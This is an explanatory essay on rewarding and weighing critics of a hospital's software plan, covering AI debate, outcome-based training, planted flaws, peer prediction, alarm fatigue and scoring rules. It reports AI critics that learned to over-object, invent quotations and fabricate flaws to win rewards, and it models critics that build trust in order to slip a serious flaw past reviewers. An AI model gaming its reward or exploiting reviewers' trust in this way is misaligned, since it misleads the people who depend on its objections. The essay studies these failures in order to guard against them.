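But the critic learned to raise too many objections. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when told to confirm correct solutions. It found some real gaps but also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. When the researchers made the judge weaker still, the critic invented quotations. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote long critiques and won almost every time. A hospital that trained a critic this way might get better plans, but it couldn't assume the critic's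 objections were real.

A judge's approval can become misleading even without training. In Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), this also happened when a program picked the answer an AI judge rated highest among several attempts at each coding or mathematics problem.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic agree with an answer instead of always attacking it. With untrained critics on code and logic puzzles, debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairs. In those pairs, judges approved fewer wrong answers and rejected right ones about as often as before. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and judges often repeated the critic's claims instead of checking them.

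Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. However, Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped during training when the judge was very weak. A hospital with a capable judge could therefore start with a single critique, after testing whether the critic spots faulty plans better than the judge does.

### Waiting for the outcome

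If a plan goes ahead, its outcome can settle a forecast. Suppose a critic states a probability q that nurses will go back to paper, and the hospital pays

$500 × [1 − (q − o)²]

where o is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. A critic who believes the chance is 30% earns $395 on average by saying so and $215 by saying 90%. Statisticians call this a proper scoring rule, because critics earn the most on average by stating what they believe.

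But a critic who says 90% may persuade the officer to cancel the plan, which leaves no outcome to score. Critics have a reason to play down serious objections if the hospital pays nothing for cancelled plans, and to exaggerate if it pays more for them than critics could expect to earn from an honest forecast.

Outcomes are easier to collect in machine-learning research, where an AI agent can propose a change to a program, run it and compare the scores. In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected about 28,000 such proposals and recorded whether each one raised, lowered or didn't change the score. They then trained critics to predict the result from a description of the change.

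The researchers first trained the critics to imitate critiques in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had predicted the right outcome. When Gemini predicted wrongly eight times, they ruled out its most common wrong answer. If it failed eight more times, they gave it the result and asked for reasoning to match. In the second stage, the critics earned +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The reward ignored their reasons, so a critic could invent a flaw and still earn +1 if its prediction was right. DeepSeek's proof checker had the same problem before DeepSeek added meta-verification.

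The larger of two critics predicted 63% of outcomes correctly, compared with 47% for untrained Gemini. That comparison is unfair to Gemini, because about two-thirds of the test proposals were ones whose exact result it had already failed to predict eight times. In the data the test was drawn from, 58% of proposals were improvements, so a critic that approved everything might have scored about 58%.

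Using the critics to choose which ideas to run is a better test. An agent produced 16 ideas at a time, and the critic picked one. Across 11 areas of machine learning, the agent's average score was 38.8 without a critic, 39.9 with Gemini as the critic, and 41.5 with the smaller trained critic. The number of runs was the same in each case, so the improvement came from choosing better ideas.

Experiments in 2023 and 2024 often found that language models were poor at checking plans, but those models are several generations old. The 2026 results suggest that what a critic has to judge matters more. In Elasky and colleagues' work, capable models were very helpful as critics when the judge could check a claim immediately. Untrained Gemini was only slightly useful for forecasting whether a research idea would work.

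A critic trained on outcomes learns only from plans that somebody ran. Bai and colleagues removed some proposals that wouldn't run, so their critic had less chance to learn what an unworkable idea looks like. This bias can grow once people act on a critic's advice. Suppose a critic objects to 40 of a hospital's 100 plans. The hospital drops those and runs the other 60, and six fail, so the critic's approvals were right 90% of the time. If only ten of the 40 rejected plans would have failed, three-quarters of its objections were false. But nobody will find out, and further training on the 60 plans won't correct the mistake.

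Running a random tenth of the rejected plans would reveal the problem, if failures do little harm. Bai and colleagues used a more selective method when they trained a second model to propose ideas. Their critic made 16 predictions about each idea, and the researchers ran the idea if at least four predictions differed from the majority. They ran only 36% of ideas, so the same number of runs supported 2.75 times as many training steps. On the test set, a similar rule caught about 70% of the critic's mistakes. The critic made the rest confidently, so the rule would have left those ideas untested. A hospital can't knowingly try a rejected plan on patients, but it could try a disputed step on a training copy of the system.

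### Planting flaws on purpose

A reviewer who plants a flaw in a plan knows that an objection identifying it is correct. OpenAI used planted bugs to train CriticGPT. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) suggests also paying people to find them. A critic who looks for real flaws may earn nothing because there may be none, but a planted flaw certainly exists, so offering a prize for it makes searching less risky.

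In the model, each critic knows what their own search would cost and searches if the expected prize is higher. Suppose there are two critics, and each one's cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10,000. A plan has a 50% chance of containing a real flaw, and finding it would be worth $20,000 to the hospital. If the flaw exists, each critic who searches has a 50% chance of finding it. The hospital has $5,000 for prizes. It can offer all of it for the real flaw, or about $3,400 for the real flaw and $1,600 for a planted one that anyone who searches will find. If both critics find the same flaw, one of them wins the prize at random.

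| | Real flaw only | With a planted flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cost at which a critic searches | $1,212 | $2,222 |
| Chance that each critic searches | 12% | 22% |
| Chance of finding the real flaw, if it exists | 12% | 21% |
| Hospital's average gain after prizes | $882 | $1,111 |

One planted flaw is enough in the model, because its effect depends on how much it adds to the reward for searching. It helps most when prize money is limited. In this example, if the budget were above about $9,400, the hospital could do just as well by raising the bounty for the real flaw.

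Critics have to trust that the planted flaw exists. The hospital could publish a coded record of the flaw before the search and reveal the key afterwards, so everyone can see it wasn't made up later. Gersbach and colleagues also suggest first reading the reports from people who found the planted flaw. That would help with objections nobody can check, since finding the flaw is some evidence that a critic read the plan carefully.

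But the model assumes that one search covers both planted and real flaws. If critics can look for planted flaws separately, the prize may draw effort away from real ones. A planted step might use different wording from the rest of the plan or contradict a later step that the hospital forgot to change. An AI critic rewarded for finding planted flaws could learn to spot these signs without learning anything about hospitals. The planner should therefore rewrite the whole section around each planted flaw, and the hospital should keep checking whether critics who find many planted flaws also find real ones.

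Planted flaws are riskier in plans than in test copies of software, because someone may carry out the altered plan. The hospital would need a sealed list of every change and a rule that nobody can approve a plan until staff have reversed them all. It's also hard to plant a flaw when nobody knows whether it would matter. The hospital can't insert a fact about how tired nurses will behave, but it can halve the support staff planned for the Saturday. A good critic should consider the altered plan riskier than the original, even if nobody knows the exact risk of either.

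### Paying critics for agreement

Another option is to ask several critics separately and pay those whose answers agree, which economists call peer prediction. Two careful critics are likely to notice the same real flaw, so agreement can indicate honest work even if nobody can verify the flaw.

Suppose that 30% of a plan's steps have a real flaw and each critic's impression of a step is right 80% of the time. If the hospital pays each critic $100 whenever two critics give the same verdict on a step, honest critics earn $68 per step on average. But they could earn $100 per step if neither ever objected.

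A better rule subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The hospital pays $100 if two critics agree about a step, and deducts $100 if one critic's verdict on that step matches the other's verdict on a different step. Honest critics object to 38% of steps, so their verdicts on different steps match 53% of the time, and they earn $68 − $53 = $15 on average. Critics who always give the same verdict earn nothing, because the deduction cancels the payment.

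| What both critics do | Simple agreement | Minus chance agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Report their honest impressions | $68 | $15 |
| Never object | $100 | $0 |
| Object to every step | $100 | $0 |
| Object only to an obvious spelling mistake, found in 30% of steps | $100 | $42 |

The last row shows the main weakness. Both critics can always see a spelling mistake, so they agree about it perfectly and earn almost three times as much as they would by looking for real flaws. The rule also penalises unusual expertise, because if only one critic compares the two allergy databases, nobody else will confirm the missing entries.

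AI critics may agree only because they are copies of the same model and make the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues studied something similar in panels of AI judges, although the judges weren't rewarded for agreeing. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time during discussion and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. When human judges voted separately, groups chose correctly 62.5% of the time after a debate, up from 43.1% before. In another experiment, discussion after the debate made almost no difference to people's accuracy.

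A hospital that tries peer prediction should therefore use different models, keep the critics apart, and reward only flaws that would change the decision. The critics would still have to judge which flaws those are, so this last rule would reduce the problem of obvious trifles but not eliminate it.

### Asking how the objection could be wrong

The hospital can also refuse to pay for vague warnings. An objection would have to name a step, explain how it would cause harm, and propose a test that could prove the objection wrong. For example, "nurses will go back to paper" could become:

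- **Step:** the Saturday switch.
- **Mechanism:** entering an order takes longer than writing it down, so busy nurses will postpone the computer work.
- **Test:** nurses finishing a night shift use a training copy for an hour. If they write fewer than one order in 20 on paper, the critic withdraws the objection.

Nurses might behave differently when watched, but the officer would still learn more from the test than from the original warning. The officer should agree on the threshold before the test, because otherwise a critic could choose one the plan is bound to fail, such as a single order on paper.

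Bai and colleagues offer some indirect evidence for giving critics a fixed structure. One version of their critic had to compare the old and new programs on a set list of criteria, while another could reason freely. Both predicted about 55% of outcomes correctly after the first stage of training. After the second, the structured critic reached 61%, but the other fell to 40% as it began to write shorter analyses and take shortcuts. Structure doesn't always help. In an experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a solver with no critic had to set out its work in numbered steps, and its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. Neither experiment required a test that could refute an objection.

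An AI critic can fill in the form for almost nothing, but testing every objection could be expensive. The hospital could instead test a random tenth of the objections and multiply the payments by ten, raising the bounty from $500 to $5,000 and the deposit from $124 to $1,240. The break-even confidence would stay at 20% as long as the hospital returned the deposits on untested objections. Few nurses could risk $1,240, and some staff will sense that a step is wrong before they can explain why, so the hospital should also let staff raise concerns without a deposit or a bounty.

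### Matching the method to the flaw

Different flaws leave different kinds of evidence, so a hospital would probably need more than one of these methods.

| Kind of flaw | Example | Most suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden in a mass of facts that a judge can check | Allergy entries missing from a few of a million records | Debate |
| Common in plans that people run often and cheaply | A software update that slows the system | Past outcomes |
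| Familiar but easy to overlook | Turning off the old system too early | Planted flaws |
| Visible to several people but hard to prove | A training schedule that is too tight | Separate critics who agree |
| A forecast that a small trial could test | Nurses going back to paper | A test named in advance |

None of these methods works well for a rare event that the hospital can't rehearse, such as the software supplier going bankrupt halfway through the switch. Debate can bring out what is known about the supplier's finances, but the hospital would learn little from one outcome about whether a critic's warning of a 5% chance was reasonable. For such risks, the hospital could pay a fixed fee for a careful assessment, whatever its conclusion, so that the critic gains nothing by sounding more certain than the evidence allows.

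## How much should a reviewer trust a critic who flags too much?

Suppose 10% of the steps in plans like the hospital's are flawed, or four of the 40, and two critics each check every step. An over-flagging critic flags 95% of the flawed steps but also 60% of the sound ones. A selective critic flags 50% of the flawed steps and 2% of the sound ones.

Let π be the base rate, meaning the share of steps that are flawed before anyone criticises them. Let h be the critic's recall and f the share of sound steps that it flags. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a flagged step has a flaw is

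πh / [πh + (1 − π)f]

and the chance that an unflagged step has one is

π(1 − h) / [π(1 − h) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

| | Over-flagging critic | Selective critic |
|---|---|---|
| Steps flagged (of 40) | 25.4 | 2.7 |
| Real flaws among them (of 4) | 3.8 | 2 |
| Chance that a flagged step is flawed | 15% | 74% |
| Chance that an unflagged step is flawed | 1.4% | 5.4% |

A flag from the over-flagging critic multiplies the odds that a step is flawed by only 1.6 (h/f), while the absence of a flag divides them by 8. For the selective critic, a flag multiplies the odds by 25 and the absence of one halves them. The officer therefore learns more from the steps the over-flagging critic leaves unflagged than from the ones it flags, and can use its list mainly to decide which steps to skip.

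This works only if the critic checked the steps it didn't flag. If it stopped after step 25, the missing flag on step 31 is no evidence that the step is sound.

A long list of false alarms doesn't prove that the critic is bad, either. Suppose a much better critic flags 95% of flawed steps and only 5% of sound ones. If 10% of the steps are flawed, 68% of its flags are right. If only 1% are flawed, 16% are right, about the same as for the over-flagging critic. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) describe this problem in automatic warning systems, where if danger is rare, even a very sensitive detector with a strict threshold gives mostly false warnings. So as AI systems write better plans, their critics' precision may fall even if the critics are no worse than before.

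### When is a flag worth acting on?

Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise, gives a rule for this. Let F be the loss from acting on a sound step and M the loss from failing to act on a flawed one. The officer should act when the chance of a flaw exceeds F/(F + M), or equivalently when

h/f > [(1 − π)/π] × (F/M)

If a critic flags a share h of flawed steps and a share f of sound ones, a flag multiplies the odds that a step is flawed by h/f, and the absence of a flag multiplies them by (1 − h)/(1 − f). The reviewer needs stronger evidence to act when flaws are rare or when acting has large downsides compared with missing a flaw.

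If acting means spending 15 minutes, worth $50, on checking a step, then F is $50 and M is the harm from the flaw minus $50. The table shows what the officer should check, assuming a check always reveals whether the flaw is real.

| Harm from a missed flaw | Check if the chance exceeds | With no critic | With the over-flagging critic | With the selective critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 17% | Nothing | Nothing | Flagged steps |
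| $1,000 | 5% | Everything | Flagged steps | Everything |
| $10,000 | 0.5% | Everything | Everything | Everything |

If a missed flaw costs $300, the over-flagging critic is useless, because a step it flags has only a 15% chance of a flaw, which isn't worth 15 minutes of checking. At $1,000, it is more useful than the selective critic. Checking all 40 steps would cost $2,000, while checking only the steps it flags costs $1,270, plus an average of $200 for the flaws it misses. The selective critic saves nothing, because the steps it doesn't flag still have a 5.4% chance of a flaw and so are worth checking too. At $10,000, neither critic is reliable enough for the officer to skip a step, though a specific objection may still make a flaw easier to recognise.

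### Do people stop listening?

Few reviewers will do these calculations. Psychologists have studied what people do instead, mostly with alarms. They use the term "cry-wolf effect" for when people stop responding to warnings after too many false ones.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 students in a simulated chemical plant. An alarm caught 80% of faulty containers but also went off for 40% of good ones. The researchers varied how many containers were faulty, so the share of alarms that were right ranged from 10% to 90%. The students had other work to do at the same time. They gained points for a right decision about a container and lost the same number for a wrong one, whether it was faulty or good.

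In the first experiment, students could not check whether an alarm was right. Of the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. Ignoring alarms was a sensible way to earn points, at least when most were false, and it left more time for the other task. It would be much less sensible in a hospital, where missing a flaw can do far more harm than checking a sound step.

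In the second experiment, students could check a container in about eight seconds, and the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of alarms were right, students checked most of them, and nobody ignored more than 90% of them. They made the right decision after 98% of these alarms. When 90% of alarms were right, that fell to 87%, because students often trusted the more accurate alarms without checking. Checking did slow their other work.

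Making the alarms take almost twice as long to check changed little. But when the researchers added a third task, three of the 12 students with the least reliable alarms went back to ignoring more than 90% of them. A hospital that wants its officer to keep reading objections should therefore make them easy to check, for example by linking each one to the relevant step, and should leave the officer enough time to check them.

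Some people respond to roughly the same share of alarms as they expect to be right. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students alarms that were right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and about 90% of the students responded this way. If the officer did the same with the over-flagging critic, they would read about four of its 25 flags. If the flags all looked alike, those four would contain, on average, 0.6 of the 3.8 real flaws. It would be better to read all of the flags or none, depending on the harm at stake.

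The cry-wolf effect is not universal. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined 497 warnings that two aircraft might come too close, 47% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They often acted before the warning came, so they were evidently watching the aircraft themselves. A reviewer who can't judge the plan without the critic lacks that independent check.

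False warnings can also do harm when people keep responding to them. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) surveyed 26 controllers who had experienced false conflict warnings. About 73% said the warnings increased their workload, and 38% said they were less aware of the traffic situation.

### Trusting a critic's silence

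Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance (acting on a warning) from reliance (not acting when there is no warning). An officer can have good reason to do one and not the other. With $1,000 flaws, the officer should rely on the over-flagging critic's silence but not on the selective critic's.

People seem sensitive to this difference. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students almost never checked containers without an alarm when the alarm's silence was right 98% of the time. When it was right 93% of the time, they checked about 40% of these containers. But under the heavier workload of the last experiment, they checked only about 9%. A busy officer may therefore rely too much on a selective critic, which misses half of the flaws.

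False alarms mainly affected compliance in these experiments, while misses affected reliance. Other studies the researchers cite found that false alarms can weaken both. An officer tired of false objections might then also doubt the critic's silence, and lose the main benefit of a critic who flags too much.

### Drug alerts and code warnings

Hospitals have long experience with a critic that flags too much, the software that checks doctors' drug orders. It may warn of an allergy, a high dose or a dangerous combination, and the doctor can override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts.

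If 90% of alerts are useless, a careful doctor will override 90% of them, so a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors have stopped reading. The share of overrides that were justified is a better measure, and it depends on the kind of alert. Experts approved of 63% to 100% of overrides for allergy alerts, but 0% to 95% for alerts about drug combinations. Differences between hospitals and in the experts' criteria probably explain part of that spread.

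In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied the records of 112 clinicians to find out why they override alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. Ancker and colleagues did not run an experiment, and they cite an earlier review that found no link between the number of alerts and the override rate. Still, removing duplicates before the officer sees the list would take little effort and carry little risk.

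Programmers at Google who see an automatic comment on their code can click "Please fix" or "Not useful". According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, the team that runs the system disables a checking tool if its "Not useful" clicks pass 10%, until its author improves it. Google allows no false warnings from checks that stop a program from being built.

Google's rule would remove the over-flagging critic at once, even when its list is worth reading. It can also penalise a correct warning that people misunderstand. One Google check flagged code that supplied too many values to a function. About once a week, someone complained that the warning was wrong, but it was right every time. The complaints stopped when the team rewrote the message to explain which placeholder the function accepted. A hospital that counts dismissed objections against a critic should first find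 out whether the officer understood them.

### Reviewing with an AI critic

An AI critic explains its objections, so people may respond to it differently than to an alarm. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studies a tool used at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. The tool reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians can ignore a yellow signal but must acknowledge a red one before continuing.

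In early tests, the tool gave too many red signals for details missing from a patient's history. The objections were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the clinics' routine too much, so Penda raised the threshold for a red signal. Penda found that clinicians may begin to ignore alerts when the threshold is too low.

The researchers then compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment, according to independent doctors who read the notes. The share of patients who later said they were not feeling better was 3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The study didn't compare different thresholds, so it doesn't show how much the change to the red signals helped.

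Some reviewers accept too much of what a critic flags. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues asked 29 developers to review programs with planted defects, sometimes starting from a review by GPT-4. The developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 had raised and concentrated on the lines it mentioned. They found a larger number of minor issues than developers who worked alone, but not of serious ones. They didn't save time, even when the researchers gave them a review that listed every planted defect, because they still had to check each comment.

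Concentrating on the flagged lines works well when a critic over-flags, because such a critic leaves few flaws elsewhere, but it works poorly when a critic is selective. People don't always accept so many flags; for example, the contractors who edited CriticGPT's reviews often deleted its comments.

How a critic presents its objections can also affect how much a reviewer trusts it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judging whether statements were true relied too much on an AI system when they saw its full answer without a confidence level. A debate between two AI answers seemed to reduce this overreliance, but people were no more accurate than without help and may have ignored the debate. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people accepted more AI answers, and were worse at spotting errors, when a second AI-written text explained the answers and recommended a decision.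 A false objection with a fluent explanation may therefore mislead a reviewer who would have ignored the same objection without one.

AI critics can also slow people down. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that developers at one company resolved 73.8% of an AI reviewer's comments, but the average time to complete a code change rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a large AI conference's trial of AI reviews of scientific papers. Some participants praised the reviews for catching technical errors that human reviewers had missed, while others complained that they were long-winded, contained factual errors and took extra mental effort to deal with.

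### Keeping a record for each critic

The officer needs to know how often a critic is right, and the obvious way to find out is to keep count. A short record can mislead, so the hospital could start every new critic with an imaginary record of ten objections, two of them real. If r of the critic's n objections then turn out to be real, the estimate is

(r + 2)/(n + 10)

A critic whose only flag was right gets 27%, not 100%, while one who was right on 15 of 20 flags gets 57%.

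A single figure for a critic's reliability is not enough. The scanner that sent curl a long list of mostly minor findings had also found one of curl's most serious flaws in years. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems on scientific papers and counted their false objections to clean copies. Among the leading systems, 30% of objections to the mathematics were false for astrophysics papers and 67% for machine-learning papers, but only 3% of general objections were false. The hospital should keep separate records for each kind of objection and each level of severity. Otherwise, a critic could build a good record on spelling mistakes and use it to support a doubtful claim about patient safety.

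A wrong record can be worse than none. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts by another AI system, 30% of which had errors. The reviewer looked something up in all 40 reviews when told the true rate, but in only 11 of 40 when told the rate was 3%. By the study's estimates, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused 135 minutes of extra work later. The reviewer's instructions stated how much time checking and later rework would take, so people might react less strongly to a false rate.

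A patient critic can also earn a good record in order to abuse it. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are unknown. Only actions can show that the other party is reliable, so that party benefits from being accurate and useful for a while, whatever their motives. In some situations, they then benefit from using their reputation to get away with a lie.

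A consultant who criticises the hospital's plans might secretly work for a rival software supplier. Honest work earns the consultant $300 per plan, and 20 more plans are coming, so the consultant's reputation is worth $6,000. A false objection that makes the hospital change supplier would earn $20,000. If the hospital is certain to discover the lie later, the consultant gains on average from lying when the chance of being believed exceeds 30%, or 3% when only two plans are left. A better record makes lying more tempting because the officer is more likely to believe the consultant.

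Suppose 5% of consultants have such a motive and behave exactly like honest ones until the right moment. After 100 correct objections, the chance that this consultant is one of them is still 5%, because an honest consultant would have had the same record. Success on small matters is therefore weak evidence about a decision worth $20,000. The officer should check any objection that would change an expensive decision, whoever makes it.

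A trusted critic can also abuse that trust by saying nothing. If the officer skips the steps that the critic doesn't flag, the critic can let one serious flaw through without making a false statement that anyone could find. The hospital can guard against this by planting some flaws in the most important steps and occasionally checking steps that nobody flagged.

### Asking for probabilities

The hospital can ask the critic to state the chance that each objection is real, instead of working out the critic's reliability from past results. People seem to find these probabilities useful. In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), participants used temperature forecasts and a computer's advice to decide whether to salt a town's roads. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), people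 are more likely to trust and follow warnings that give a probability.

To keep critics honest about the probabilities, the hospital can use the same proper scoring rule as for forecasts. Averaged over many objections, the squared error in that rule is known as the Brier score:

B = (1/N) × Σ(q<sub>i</sub> − o<sub>i</sub>)²

Here N is the number of objections, q<sub>i</sub> is the probability the critic gave to objection i, and o<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the flaw was real and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. If a critic believes the chance is p and states q, the expected score for that objection is

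p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what the critic says, and the second is smallest when q equals p, so the critic does best by being honest.

Suppose that the over-flagging critic raises 25 objections, and 15% are real on average. The table compares three ways of labelling them.

| Stated probabilities | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 90% for all 25 | 0.69 |
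| 15% for all 25 | 0.13 |
| 55% for five and 5% for the other 20, both accurate | 0.09 |

Saying 15% every time is honest, but it doesn't help the officer choose what to read. The last critic scores better because it can tell which objections are more likely to be right.

Critics can exploit the score if they choose what to object to. A critic who assigns a 15% probability to each of 25 objections could add 75 far-fetched ones, give each an accurate probability of 1%, and improve the average score from 0.13 to 0.04. To avoid rewarding this noise, the hospital should require a probability for every step of the plan and score them all.

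Even then, the less useful critic can get the better score. If both original critics state accurate probabilities, the over-flagging one says 15% for the steps it would flag and 1.4% for the rest. It scores 0.086 over the whole plan, barely better than the 0.090 for saying 10% about every step. The selective critic scores 0.061. But when a missed flaw costs $1,000, the over-flagging critic is the one that saves the officer work.

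The Brier score barely penalizes a critic for confusing a 1% chance of a flaw with a 5% chance, but the officer's decision to check depends on that difference. The hospital could instead score critics by the officer's costs, charging them $50 for each sound step rated above 5% and $950 for each flawed step rated below 5%. A critic still can't do better than to report honestly, but this rule scores a 20% rating the same as a 90% rating.

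### Ranking objections and limiting the list

If the critic gives a probability for each objection, the officer can read the most likely ones first. With the critic in the last row of the table, an officer who reads only the top five gets 2.75 real flaws on average in 75 minutes. Five objections picked at random would average 0.75.

The order of objections should depend on harm as well as probability. A 55% chance of a $300 problem means an average loss of $165, while a 5% chance of a $10,000 problem means an average loss of $500, so the objection about the $10,000 problem should come first even though it's probably false.

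A critic can move a weak objection up the list by exaggerating the harm, or split one flaw into several objections to fill the top places. The hospital can limit exaggeration by setting harm ratings for common kinds of flaw in advance, much as Penda gave its tool examples of what deserved a red signal. It can also merge objections that a single change would fix.

A limit also helps a critic who wants the hospital to overlook a flaw. The critic can list the flaw sixth, knowing that the officer will read only five objections, and later point out that it was on the list. The officer should therefore also read at least one randomly chosen objection from beyond the limit.

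### Checking what the reviewer dismissed

If the officer wrongly dismisses a real flaw, the critic's record gets worse, which gives the officer more reason to dismiss the critic's next objection. The record can keep getting worse even though the critic is right. A second person can break this cycle by checking a random sample of dismissed objections.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* describes such a check on drug alerts at clinics linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The researchers randomly chose eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode the most alerts about drug combinations. They judged 68% of the 496 overrides appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. Clinicians who override less might have made fewer mistakes. Korom and colleagues report that Penda's staff also reviewed 100 random cases from an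 earlier version of their tool, and that in many of them clinicians had not acted on correct advice.

A small sample can easily miss real flaws. Suppose the officer has dismissed 200 objections and ten were real. A random check of 20 has about a 64% chance of including at least one of the ten. If the check finds none, the share of real flaws could still be as high as 14%. To be 95% confident that the share is below 5%, the hospital would need to check about 60 objections and find no real flaws.

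A critic who wants the dismissed flaws to stay hidden can add 800 trivial objections. If the officer dismisses those too, a check of 20 has only about an 18% chance of including a real flaw. The hospital can prevent this by sampling each severity level separately and checking more of the objections that allege the most serious harm. The checker should also see some objections the officer accepted, without knowing which are which, because someone who knows the officer dismissed an objection may be inclined to dismiss it too.
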